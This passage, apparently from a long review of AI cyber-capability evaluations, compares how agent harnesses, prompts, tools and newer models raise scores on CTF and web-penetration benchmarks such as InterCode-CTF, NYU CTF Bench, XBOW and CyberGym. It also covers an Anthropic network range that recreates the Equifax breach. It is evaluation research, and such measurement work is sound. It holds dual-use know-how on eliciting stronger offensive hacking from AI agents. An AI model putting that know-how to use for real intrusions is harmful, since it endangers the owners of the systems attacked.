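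Some of the generated programs also had an unintended and much easier way to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 over 20 attempts with the original prompt and 0.55 in Naptime. That 23-point difference is the best estimate of what the harness added on this test, and it is less than half of the headline 52 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime than without it when given one attempt (0.22 against 0.27), but much better when given 20 (0.58 against 0.32). Glazunov and Brand had hoped a model would consider several hypotheses within one attempt, but they found this inefficient and got better results from separate attempts.

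Memorised answers probably don't explain these results, since Meta generated most of the tests at random. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta accepted the criticism, cited Naptime's gains and acknowledged that it had tested models without a task-specific harness. Scores for newer models on the two memory tests are hard to find, but GPT-4 Turbo already has the maximum score on the buffer overflow test.

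### InterCode-CTF from 2023 to 2024

InterCode-CTF has a longer history, but its results are harder to compare because each team changed several things at once. In the 2023 baseline, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks through a command line, and *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* notes that it struggled with tasks that required several steps of investigation. According to Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, Google DeepMind reported in March 2024 that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 tasks, and in September 2024 a harness called EnIGMA reached 72 of 100. EnIGMA mainly added interactive tools, which let a model work with programs that stay open and wait for more input. In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues solved 81 of 85 tasks without these tools.

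GPT-4 never ran in Palisade's improved harness, so the rise from 40% to 95% does not show how much GPT-4 improved. Turtayev and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 only in their baseline, a copy of the original design with ten turns and a short memory. In one attempt it solved 40 of their 85 tasks, the same number as in 2023. The percentage rose from 40 to 47 only because they had removed 15 unusable tasks. With ten attempts, GPT-4 solved 53. This gain of 13 tasks was the only one the study found for GPT-4, and it came from the extra attempts rather than a better harness.

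In the baseline, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 (51%) in ten. In the improved harness, with GPT-4o writing the plan as well as the thoughts and commands, it solved 79 (93%) in five attempts. Turtayev and colleagues developed the improved harness on the same tasks, so some of that gain may not carry over to others.

In their baseline harness, o1-preview solved 49 tasks in one attempt and GPT-4o solved 26. In the final agent, o1-preview only wrote the plan, and the agent solved two fewer tasks when GPT-4o replaced it. Because o1-preview never wrote the commands in the new harness, these figures don't fully compare the two models across both harnesses. But an agent with no plan, and therefore without o1-preview, solved 78 tasks, so at most three of the tasks solved in the 95% result might depend on the newer model.

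Turtayev and colleagues made one change at a time to the final agent and gave it five attempts per task:

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| Commands stop after ten seconds instead of five minutes | 78 |
| Ten turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original method of reading the model's commands | 73 |
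| GPT-4o-mini writes the thoughts and commands | 71 |

Most of these differences are two to four tasks and could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated. GPT-4o solved eight fewer tasks with the original method of reading commands, which is harder to attribute to chance. This suggests that it often chose the right action but wrote it in a form that the older harness couldn't use. In the last row, GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, solved 71 tasks with o1-preview's plan. GPT-4 solved only 53 in the old harness, with twice the attempts.

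The rows don't add up to the whole gain. Without the GPT-4o-mini row, and with the plan counted only once, they total 21 tasks, but GPT-4o gained 36, going from 43 to 79. Two of the larger changes, the ReAct pattern and the longer memory, have no row of their own. Turtayev and colleagues consider ReAct their most important improvement, and their first ReAct agent, with GPT-4o and ten turns, reached 83%. Removing one part from a finished agent also understates that part's value if another part can do the same job. For example, an agent with 30 turns can install missing software itself, so pre-installed software matters less than it would with ten turns.

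Repeated attempts helped less than the single-attempt scores would suggest. If GPT-4 had a 47% chance on every task, ten independent attempts would solve nearly all of them. It solved 62%, and GPT-4o, at 31% per attempt, solved 51%. So these models had almost no chance of solving a large part of the test set in the old harness. The improved harness, with five attempts, solved most of the tasks that GPT-4o had failed ten times, so those failures can't have been mostly bad luck.

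### Was EnIGMA necessary?

Turtayev and colleagues argue that their result shows that EnIGMA's interactive tools aren't needed to perform well on this test set. EnIGMA's 72% and Palisade's 95% aren't directly comparable, because EnIGMA was scored on 100 tasks and Palisade on 85 of them. EnIGMA's score on those 85 is between 67% and 85%, depending on how many of the other 15 it solved. If those 15 tasks were already broken when EnIGMA ran, its score is closer to 85%, and the gap is smaller than it appears. The budgets also differed. EnIGMA stopped at $3 per task, according to *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), while Palisade allowed five attempts of 30 turns each.

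A command line, a good memory and a reliable command format appear to be enough for high-school tasks. This doesn't show whether interactive tools help on harder tasks, since Turtayev and colleagues didn't run their agent on NYU CTF Bench. Many evaluators have nevertheless chosen simple designs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for instance, tests models on Cybench with only a command line, Python and a tool for submitting the flag, and averages three runs per task.

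### CTFAgent

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, first tested what the models knew. They wrote 1,996 multiple-choice questions from published solutions to past competitions, then asked the same questions without the options. GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024 version) correctly answered 86% of the multiple-choice questions and 52% of the open ones. Ji and colleagues took this to mean that the model had most of the necessary knowledge but often failed to apply it to the problem it was given. The gap somewhat exaggerates that failure, because multiple-choice answers are easier to guess.

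The CTFAgent harness uses retrieval to give the model relevant information as it works. When the model reads a piece of code, the harness searches a database of past solutions and adds the two closest matches to the prompt. When the model proposes an approach, the harness searches again for instructions on carrying it out. CTFAgent also provides a better working environment, with a live connection to remote servers, hints on using particular tools, and a decompiler (a program that turns compiled software back into readable code) that produces clearer output.

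GPT-4 Turbo had one attempt of up to 30 rounds per task. Ji and colleagues also ran it with each half of the harness removed, which, together with the original harnesses, fills a grid like the one in the previous section. The counts are tasks solved:

| | Original harness | Better environment only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (100 tasks) | 39 | 59 | 61 | 73 |
| NYU CTF Bench (200 tasks) | about 8 | 13 | 8 | 18 |

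On InterCode-CTF, the better environment added 20 solved tasks by itself and 12 on top of retrieval, while retrieval added 22 by itself and 14 on top of the better environment. The gains overlap by eight tasks, presumably because either kind of help was enough for some tasks. On NYU CTF Bench, retrieval instead helped more in the better environment, adding five tasks there and none in the original one. Perhaps advice on how to exploit a flaw is of little use until the model can carry it out. With so few solved tasks, though, this difference could well be chance.

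Ji and colleagues report improvements of 85% on InterCode-CTF and more than 120% on NYU CTF Bench, the harder test. The NYU percentage is larger because the old score was so low that solving ten more tasks more than doubled it. In percentage points, the gain was 34 on InterCode-CTF and five on NYU CTF Bench. The odds of solving a task rose a little over fourfold on InterCode-CTF and a little over twofold on NYU CTF Bench. If the old and new scores came from separate samples, the 95% margin on the five-point gain would be almost five points, so the NYU result is much less certain than the InterCode one.

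The NYU comparison probably understates the harness gain in one respect. CTFAgent had one attempt at each task, while the original score, which Ji and colleagues took from Shao and colleagues, counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The comparison could also overstate the gain if CTFAgent's retrieval database contained solutions to the test tasks. The database came from solutions to more than 700 competitions over five years, a period that overlaps with the contests in the test set. The filters that Ji and colleagues describe concern the length and format of the solutions, whereas Zhuo and colleagues, who used similar material for training, removed solutions from the competitions they tested on.

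The improvement from the environment doesn't depend on that database and accounts for a good part of the total. Results from a newer contest, picoCTF 2024, are also somewhat reassuring. CTFAgent solved 19 challenges and placed in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 participants, while the harness from NYU CTF Bench solved 12 and placed in the top 47.2%.

Ji and colleagues also recorded when the agent found a valid approach, whether or not it went on to recover the flag. On InterCode-CTF, the agent found one on 48 tasks with the original harness, 69 with retrieval alone and 76 with the environment alone. These counts don't fit well with their suggestion that the environment helps mainly with carrying out an approach. It seems to help at least as much with understanding the problem, which makes sense if a clearer decompiler lets the model read the program.

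Like Turtayev and colleagues, Ji and colleagues brought in o1-preview at the end. It attempted only the 27 InterCode-CTF tasks that GPT-4 Turbo had failed, and solved 11 of them. The older model's score is therefore 73, while the combined score of 84 reflects two models and a second chance at the hard tasks. The extra 11 aren't purely due to a better model, because Ji and colleagues also had to adapt the harness with a ReAct prompt for o1-preview, which couldn't call tools in the usual way.

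### What newer models score

Newer models can easily solve most of InterCode-CTF. *Capture the Flags* tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on the tasks written in Python, with three runs of up to 200,000 tokens each. All four models reliably solved 19 of these tasks, well within the token budget, and the paper describes several of the tasks as no longer useful for telling models apart. All four models are old by late 2026. Complete InterCode-CTF results for current leading models are hard to find, probably because few evaluators would learn anything from them.

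Zhuo and colleagues ran open-weight models in EnIGMA+, a revised EnIGMA that replaces the $3 budget with a 40-turn limit and shortens long outputs more simply. With one attempt per task, the 2025 model Qwen3-32B solved 65.9% of the 91 InterCode-CTF tasks that the team could get to work. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, solved 41.8%, about the same as GPT-4 did in 2023. Because the harness had also improved, this doesn't show that Qwen3-8B is as capable as GPT-4 was.

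Zhuo and colleagues then trained the models on simulated transcripts of hacking tasks, in the format that EnIGMA uses. Qwen3-32B rose to 82.4% in the same harness. SWE-agent-LM-7B, a smaller model already trained for software work, rose from 0% to 46.2%. It had failed to follow basic instructions before the extra training, so its initial score reflected a poor fit with the harness as well as a lack of skill. Training can therefore close some of the same gaps as a new harness, but a re-test of an unaltered older model can't include it.

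NYU CTF Bench remains harder, at least in published harnesses. Qwen3-32B solved 4.7% of it in EnIGMA+ before the extra training and 13.5% afterwards. In *CTFusion* (2026), the best of six combinations of model and harness was GPT-4.1 in EnIGMA, at 19.4% over three attempts. Across the study's three models, EnIGMA averaged 16.3% and a rival harness, D-CIPHER, averaged 12.6%. None of these models is a current leader and EnIGMA dates from 2024, so the low scores could reflect the model, the harness or both.

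The UK AI Security Institute ran the closest thing to a current test in February 2026, as reported in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026). It tested leading models on challenges that included public sets for high-school and university students. The best models solved nearly all of the medium-to-hard challenges, and a substantial share of the hardest ones within a fixed token budget. The Institute's challenges aren't identical to those in NYU CTF Bench, but the contrast with 19% makes it doubtful that the low NYU scores reflect what a 2026 model could do in a good harness.

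### Handicaps and extensions

Glazunov and Brand argue that a test has to let a model form, test and revise hypotheses where a human expert would work that way. This suggests a rough way to classify harness gains. The new harness removed a handicap if a skilled person would have struggled under the original conditions for reasons unrelated to hacking skill, and it extended an already adequate set-up if that person could have worked normally.

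By this standard, Naptime's buffer overflow result comes almost entirely from removing a handicap. Few security researchers could write the exact input without running the program or making notes. Most of Palisade's gain also comes from removing handicaps, since no competitor would accept a limit of ten commands, a memory of five steps and an interface that rejected correct commands because of their format. CTFAgent's live connection removed a handicap too. In the older harnesses, the agent saw a remote server's replies only after the exchange had finished, so it couldn't react to them.

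There are fewer clear examples of extensions. When Palisade used o1-preview for the plan, its agent solved two more tasks. Turtayev and colleagues also tried Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of action and keeps the most promising, but it did no better than the agent they already had. These results don't prove that extensions are weak, because the agent without a plan had already solved 78 of 85 tasks, and even a perfect planner could have solved only seven more.

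Retrieval is harder to classify. Ji and colleagues note that human competitors routinely consult websites and their own notes, so lacking retrieval would be a handicap. But a system that automatically supplies the closest past solutions at the right moment provides more than most people get from a search engine. If retrieval counts as an extension, it is the strongest one in these studies, with 14 more InterCode-CTF tasks solved in an environment that was already good.

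Researchers can lift a ban on reasoning only once, so GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 0.02 to 0.71 gives no reason to expect a comparable jump from the next harness. There is good reason, however, to distrust other scores from tests with similar restrictions.

### What a score near 100% leaves out

Once GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 on buffer overflows, no further harness could raise the result, but the model was still unreliable, scoring 0.71 on a single attempt. Palisade's 95% also doesn't show the number of attempts. If an agent solves 95% of tasks in at least one of five attempts, its expected score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 19% to 95%. The low end is implausible because the agent would have to solve each of those tasks in exactly one of the five attempts, but the total alone isn't enough to narrow the range.

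Palisade's agent has a perfect score in binary exploitation, where the attacker takes control of a compiled program, but missing tasks had reduced the category from four tasks to one. Turtayev and colleagues also saw the agent submit flags that belonged to other tasks, which suggests that some answers were in its training data. When they told an agent to submit flags without working on the tasks, it got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, so they may have been easy to guess, and the check didn't settle whether the training data contained the answers.

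Easy tasks also fail to show differences that harder ones would. In the same harness, with a single attempt per task, GPT-4 Turbo solved 73% of the high-school tasks in InterCode-CTF and 9% of the university tasks in NYU CTF Bench. A model could score near 100% on the first set and get almost any score on the second. Glazunov and Brand were similarly cautious about Naptime, because their test programs always contained a flaw that the model could reach through the command line, whereas much of a security researcher's work is deciding where in a large system to look.

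A remaining elicitation gap is easier to find in failure logs than in the score. CTFAgent deliberately improved on earlier harnesses, yet 82% of its failures on InterCode-CTF came from reaching the limit of 30 rounds. Ji and colleagues think the live connection contributed to this, because it delivers output in many small pieces, each of which uses up a round. On NYU CTF Bench, 43% of the failures hit the same limit, another 15% exceeded the model's context window, and in another 37% the model gave up. GPT-4 Turbo might have solved some of these tasks with more rounds or a harness that prompted it to continue, but Ji and colleagues also found that after a wrong start it often stopped working on the problem and wrote about the importance of hacking competitions.

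## Experiments that vary model and harness separately

CTFAgent and Palisade's agent had weak competition, because the older harnesses they beat cut short the model's memory or rejected its commands. By 2026, anyone could download a general coding assistant without those faults. A specialised security harness has to beat such an assistant running the same model before developers can credit a high score to the harness's design. Dhakal and colleagues, of Kroda Labs, made this comparison for two specialised harnesses on the 104 XBOW web applications.

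### Three coding assistants with GPT-5

To choose a plain agent, the researchers first ran Codex, OpenCode and Pi with GPT-5 on all 104 tasks, twice each, with a limit of $0.75 per task. Before every attempt, their software planted a new random flag in the target, so a model couldn't score by remembering a published one. The agent received the target's web address and worked from an isolated directory on Kali Linux. The set-up had no added security planning, long-term memory or separate check of the exploit.

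| | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

Codex averaged 67.3%, OpenCode 53.4% and Pi 50%. Codex's first-pass lead over each of the others was statistically significant (p = 0.015 against OpenCode and 0.023 against Pi). A single pass is still an unreliable basis for a ranking. With nothing changed, Pi solved 12 fewer tasks on its second pass than on its first, a drop as large as Codex's first-pass lead over it. Codex solved 70 tasks in each pass, but 22 tasks were solved in only one of the two passes.

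Codex also cost more than twice as much. OpenCode and Pi were cheaper because they stopped earlier on many of the tasks they failed. Dhakal and colleagues argue that Codex turns its extra exploration into solved tasks, but the costs suggest that higher spending explains much of its lead. Two OpenCode passes together cost $23.86, less than one Codex pass, and solved 67 tasks between them against Codex's 70. Two Pi passes solved 65 for $24. A flag is easy to check, so a user can run the cheaper assistant twice and keep whichever result is correct. At roughly equal cost, then, Codex's lead over OpenCode shrinks from about 15 tasks to three, and its lead over Pi from about 18 to five.

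GPT-5 may also suit Codex unusually well, because OpenAI makes both. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested no models from other companies.

They then gave Codex security instructions as either a detailed task prompt or a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the task). With the detailed prompt, Codex solved 64 tasks on the first pass and 58 on the second. With the system prompt, it solved 60 and 68. Codex used more tokens and commands with either prompt than it did by default, and each pass cost about $5 more, so it didn't fail tasks by stopping early.

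Judging by how many tasks changed outcome between passes, chance could produce a gap of about six tasks between two such averages. The detailed prompt scored nine tasks below the default, so it probably hurt performance. The system prompt scored six below, which might be chance. Neither result supports the idea that a specialised harness succeeds mainly by telling the model how to think about security.

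### What the specialised harnesses added

Dhakal and colleagues compared two specialised harnesses, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2, with a plain agent, Codex. For each harness, they subtracted Codex's score from the harness's score with the same model to get an architecture residual. MAPTA divides the work between a coordinator, sandboxed agents and a validator that requires a working exploit. PentestGPT V2 has the 38 tools, memory and search described earlier.

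| | Published score | Plain Codex, average | Residual | Plain Codex, solved at least once in two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA, GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2, GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

If the specialised systems vary from run to run about as much as plain Codex does, and each published score comes from one run, then MAPTA's residual of 9.6 points is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and PentestGPT V2's residual of 5.2 by about 7. MAPTA therefore probably added something, but PentestGPT V2's residual could be zero.

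Dhakal and colleagues propose a scale for interpreting residuals, on which a gap of up to 5 points makes two systems practically comparable and a gap above 15 is a substantial advantage. PentestGPT V2's gap exceeds the 5-point limit by 0.2 points, which means very little because one task is worth almost a full point.

The drop from 9.6 to 5.2 is not evidence that harnesses add less to newer models, because the harness changed along with the model. A fair test would run the same harness, either MAPTA or PentestGPT V2, with both versions of GPT.

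Plain Codex with GPT-5 solved 81 tasks in at least one of two attempts, against MAPTA's 80. With GPT-5.2 it solved 92, against about 88 for PentestGPT V2. The specialised systems would presumably also improve with a second attempt, so neither comparison is like for like. Still, both totals show that a general assistant could solve most of the same tasks as the specialised systems, or at least as many. Two Codex passes cost $55.42, compared with $21.38 for MAPTA's run, so someone paying for the results might reasonably prefer MAPTA.

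The cost comparison with PentestGPT V2 is less informative because it compares a median with a mean. PentestGPT V2's developers report a median of $0.18 per task, while plain Codex with GPT-5.2 averaged $0.49. Failures raised the Codex average, costing a mean of $1.43 compared with $0.25 for successes. The Codex median was probably much closer to $0.25.

The main weakness of the study is that Dhakal and colleagues didn't run MAPTA or PentestGPT V2 themselves. They took the scores from other papers, where the budgets and the copy of the tasks were different. If some of the roughly 40 targets that Dhakal and colleagues repaired were already broken when MAPTA ran, its published score is too low and its residual too small. If the repairs made some tasks harder, the error is in the opposite direction.

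Bui and Rossi (2026), of Huawei, avoided this problem by building their own agent architectures, of increasing complexity, and testing them on 30 web tasks with several models. Plain Claude Code solved 19 tasks, about as many as the engineered systems. With only 30 tasks, the 95% interval around that score runs from 46% to 78%, so the experiment could miss a residual as large as MAPTA's. Researchers who build several architectures for one comparison may also tune each one less than a team promoting a single system would.

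### Newer models in plain Codex

Dhakal and colleagues next kept Codex and its default prompt and changed only the model. The average rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. Each step added 12.5 percentage points, more than either specialised harness added to plain Codex. Over two passes, the three models solved 81, 92 and 99 tasks at least once, respectively.

The spending limit rose with the model, from $0.75 per task to $1.50 and then $5. To check how much that mattered, Dhakal and colleagues counted the tasks that GPT-5.5 solved for no more than $0.75 each. There were 89, compared with the 81 that GPT-5 solved with two attempts. GPT-5.5 also processed only 103 million tokens over two passes, compared with 184 million for GPT-5 and 289 million for GPT-5.2. A larger budget therefore can't explain most of the improvement. The size of the gain with GPT-5.2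 is less certain, because the software enforced that model's limit using a placeholder price.

Memorised solutions could account for some of the model gain, since newer models may have seen more discussion of the XBOW tasks in training. Randomising the flag doesn't rule this out, because a model can still reproduce the steps for reaching it. Memorisation mostly doesn't affect the comparisons between harnesses with the same model.

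The gains also varied with the type of flaw. On 13 tasks involving template injection, a flaw in how a website assembles its pages, success rose from 50% with GPT-5 to 92% with GPT-5.5. On seven tasks involving an application's business rules, success fell from 79% to 71% and then rose to 86%, though with so few tasks the dip may be noise. Dhakal and colleagues expect specialised harnesses to help most where an agent must keep track of many credentials, work through a browser or abandon a weak line of attack, but they didn't test this.

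PentestGPT V2 outperformed plain Codex when both ran GPT-5.2. PentestGPT V2's best published score, 91%, came from running it with Claude Opus 4.5. Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than that, so a leaderboard showing only these last two entries would make the specialised harness look useless.

### One model in several harnesses

In 2024, Cybench tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four harnesses: the standard one, the versions with a persistent terminal and with web search discussed earlier, and one that asked for a command without any written reasoning. The models tied in the standard harness, but Claude scored slightly higher with the terminal and with web search. The differences are small enough to be chance, so they are mainly a reason not to rank models by their scores in a single harness.

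A newer experiment on 33 of the Cybench tasks found much larger differences. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran five harnesses with alias2-mini, a model of middling ability. They chose it partly because a leading model would solve most of the easy tasks in any harness, which would hide the differences between harnesses. They limited each attempt to the task's estimated solving time.

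Claude Code and Codex each solved 15 tasks. Mistral's coding assistant and GCAI, a small security harness of about 1,300 lines, each solved ten. CAI, an established security framework, solved seven. CAI and the two leaders used the same model, and the gap of 24 percentage points between them is just large enough to rule out chance, since the margin is about 22 points if the runs count as separate samples.

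Favouritism doesn't explain the ranking, since most of the paper's authors work for Alias Robotics, whose own CAI finished last. A likelier explanation is that CAI restricted the model. It offered few tools, set a limit of 100 turns and issued only 386 commands across all 33 tasks, about 12 per task, while Claude Code issued more than 250 per task. A security harness evidently doesn't always elicit more from a model than a general assistant would. GCAI also had the advantage that a language model had repeatedly rewritten its code, keeping a revision only if it scored better on Cybench tasks, but this didn't help it enough.

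The four harnesses in the main comparison, which excluded Mistral's, solved 17 tasks between them. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran those four in parallel, they solved 19 tasks with shared notes and 17 without. The researchers conclude that combining different harnesses works best. Part of the benefit may come from having more attempts, and running Claude Code four times would have shown how much. The two-task difference from sharing notes could also be luck. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated one attack scenario 100 times per agent and found success rates between 25% and 85%, depending on the model, so one attempt is weak evidence of whether an agent can solve a particular task.

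The choice of harness affected the overall success rate less on CyberGym, which uses real vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in two general coding agents, OpenHands and Codex, and two agents built for capture-the-flag tasks, EnIGMA and the Cybench agent. They set limits so that each agent spent about $2 per task on average. All four had similar success rates, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly double the best single agent's score.

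Wang and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that the agents have complementary strengths. They observed that OpenHands chained commands efficiently, while the two specialised agents relied more on writing scripts. But as in the Alias experiment, four runs of one agent would also solve more tasks than a single run. Plain Codex gained 11 tasks on XBOW from a second pass alone. Without repeated runs of each CyberGym agent, we can't tell how much of the near-doubling comes from their different designs.

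Changing the model in a fixed harness made a bigger difference. In OpenHands, with extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the tasks, its predecessor Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 12% and GPT-4.1 about 9%. Models that other teams had trained specifically to fix software in OpenHands solved at most 2%, so training in the harness didn't make up for their other weaknesses.

The reasoning setting had the largest effect. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22% with high reasoning, while the two Claude models gained only modestly. A comparison using GPT-5's minimal setting would have ranked it below Claude Sonnet 4, even though it scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with high reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini scored low because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation. This is partly a harness failure, since a harness could reply automatically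 or tell the model that nobody is there to answer.

### Tools, prompts and settings

In the published results described earlier, the best combination reached 19.4% on NYU CTF Bench. Newer models with a later harness have scored much higher. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026) ran ten models from seven providers on all 200 tasks, using an extended version of D-CIPHER, a harness that divides the work between a planner and executors. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 59% and Gemini 3 Pro 52%.

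The study used a factorial design, which tests settings in combination instead of adding improvements one after another. Replacing general-purpose Ubuntu Linux with Kali Linux and more than 100 installed security tools raised the score by 9.5 points, or 19 tasks. On the high-school tasks of InterCode-CTF, Palisade's agent had solved only three fewer tasks without its extra software. University-level tasks may depend more on specialised programs, or the agent may run out of time before it can install them.

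Adding tips for each task category or automatically written prompts often lowered scores when the environment was already well equipped. Pairing a stronger planner with a weaker executor, or the reverse, gave no meaningful benefit, much as in Palisade's agent. Agents that used one model throughout did better than mixed ones.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results from the government institutes' exercise mentioned earlier. The institutes ran two open models, labelled E and F, ten times on each of Cybench's 40 tasks and 79 tasks from InterCode-CTF, then changed one thing at a time.

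Two prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning lowered the average score in nearly every case. On InterCode-CTF, model E's score fell from 67.5% to 62% with one prompt and 62.8% with the other, while model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. The prompts had no significant effect in a statistical model fitted to the whole exercise, so the losses may not be real, but there was no sign of a gain.

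These results are compatible with Project Naptime's finding that one added sentence greatly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's score. That sentence supplied a goal that the original prompt had left out, whereas the default prompts in the later experiments already made the goal clear. The additions in those experiments mostly told a model how to do something it was already doing.

Removing either the Python tool or the command-line tool also had no significant effect on scores. Both programs were still installed, so the models got around the restriction by running Python from the command line or commands from within Python. Without the Python tool, however, model E used 13 times as many tokens on InterCode-CTF, and model F used 120 times as many. Under a small token budget, the same change might have lowered their scores sharply. Seah and colleagues suggest removing the programs themselves in future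 tests.

Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, lowered model E's scores. Model F was less sensitive, perhaps because other settings already limited its randomness. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million made almost no difference to model E, even though it had hit the limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. It seems to have been repeating itself in those attempts. Of its baseline transcripts, 55% contained consecutive steps with nearly identical reasoning, compared with 4% for model F, which tended to give up instead.

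Those habits suggest that model E would benefit from a harness that interrupts repeated reasoning, and model F from one that encourages it to continue. The exercise tested neither harness. Its variations were small compared with the differences between Palisade's old and new harnesses, so the lack of significant effects doesn't mean that harnesses are unimportant. Broken tasks also limited how much any variation could improve the results. An automatic review of InterCode-CTF transcripts found that internet access failed in almost all of about 40 hard tasks, a problem that changing the prompt can't fix.

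*CTFusion* reports a test for memorised answers on NYU CTF Bench, in which D-CIPHER was told not to use any knowledge of the task from its training. Its score fell by about a third with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the paper attributes much of D-CIPHER's success to recalled or reconstructed solutions. That may be right, and it would mean that the 59% for Claude Opus 4.5 also depends partly on memory. But telling a model to rely only on its own reasoning could also discourage it from using legitimate security knowledge. Other added prompts lowered scores without mentioning memory, so the one-third drop is best treated as an upper estimate of the contamination.

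### A toolkit for attacking networks

A capture-the-flag task usually involves one file or server. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, and an attacker has to find the machines, break into one and move on to others. Anthropic compared its models Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on a range that recreates the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. It tested both with an ordinary Kali Linux command line. It also tested Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a short request, such as one to search a network or move to another machine, into the commands needed to carry it out.

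With ordinary tools, Sonnet 3.5 never found the target network. It searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped. With the Incalmo toolkit, it completed the attack and copied data from 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without Incalmo in two of five trials. It identified the outdated software on the web server, recalled a known flaw and wrote a working exploit.

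Anthropic infers that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan the attack but lacked the technical knowledge and persistence to carry it out. This seems only partly justified, because Incalmo identified and exploited the vulnerability automatically, leaving the model few decisions to make. Running a script that calls Incalmo's commands in a fixed order would show how much planning the range required, as the script test did for the trade-records task discussed earlier.

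Two successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 77%. The flaw was also famous and eight years old when Sonnet 4.5 came out, so the model's training data would have covered it extensively. Without the toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of the nine ranges Anthropic tested. Newer models had therefore removed the need for the toolkit on only some networks, even though Anthropic had released several models between Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Both models are old by late 2026, and current ones may need the toolkit less.

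### Do harnesses matter more than model generations?

*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, written by competitors and organisers at the University of Warwick, claims that the gap between a model alone and a model in an agentic harness is larger in every benchmark than the gap between successive model generations. It cites Cybench, NYU CTF Bench and InterCode as its main evidence but gives no figures for either gap.

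Taken literally, the claim is nearly always trivially true, because a model without a harness can't send a request to a web server and would score about zero on XBOW. Adding plain Codex to GPT-5 then accounts for all 67 points, and no step between model generations could match that. But Codex without a model would also score zero. When neither part works alone, the researcher ends up attributing the whole score to whichever part they add last, which is the extreme case of the order problem described earlier.

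The more useful comparison is between two working harnesses. For several of the test sets, there are measurements of both kinds, in percentage points:

| Test set | New harness, same model | New model, same harness |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 42 (GPT-4o, Palisade's baseline to its improved harness) | 27 (GPT-4o to o1-preview) |
| XBOW | 17 (GPT-5, Pi to Codex) | 12.5 (GPT-5 to GPT-5.2) |
| XBOW | 9.6 (GPT-5, Codex to MAPTA) | 12.5 (GPT-5 to GPT-5.2) |
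| XBOW | 5.2 (GPT-5.2, Codex to PentestGPT V2) | 12.5 (GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5) |
| CyberGym | Little difference (GPT-4.1, four agents) | 6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4) |

The claim holds comfortably on InterCode-CTF. The 42 points may understate the harness gain, because GPT-4o had ten attempts in the old harness and five in the new one. The claim fails on CyberGym. On XBOW, it depends on the starting harness, because moving from Pi to Codex gained more than a new model did, while moving from Codex to a specialised harness gained less. The same is true on the log-odds scale. MAPTA multiplied the odds of solving a task by about 1.6 and PentestGPT V2 by about 1.4, while the two model upgrades multiplied them by 1.9 and 3.

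The largest harness gains again came from removing handicaps, such as those in Palisade's baseline or in CAI, with its 12 commands per task. Once a model has a good general assistant, there is less for a specialised harness to fix. Anthropic's ranges are an exception. An ordinary command line doesn't restrict the model there, but Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on five of the nine ranges only with Incalmo, which supplied skills the model lacked.

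NYU CTF Bench is harder to use as evidence. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports that the original D-CIPHER solved 19% of it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The extended version solved 59% with Claude Opus 4.5. If moving to Kali Linux added 9.5 points here too, the newer model and the other changes to D-CIPHER account for the remaining 30 or so. The gain seems to come mainly from the model, but it spans several model generations, and these scores don't show how much each one contributed.

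"Generation" is a loose unit. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are updates within one numbered series, yet they already raised scores more than the specialised harnesses did. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 would double the model gain to 25 points. Months are a less arbitrary unit, and a later section converts the XBOW residuals into months.

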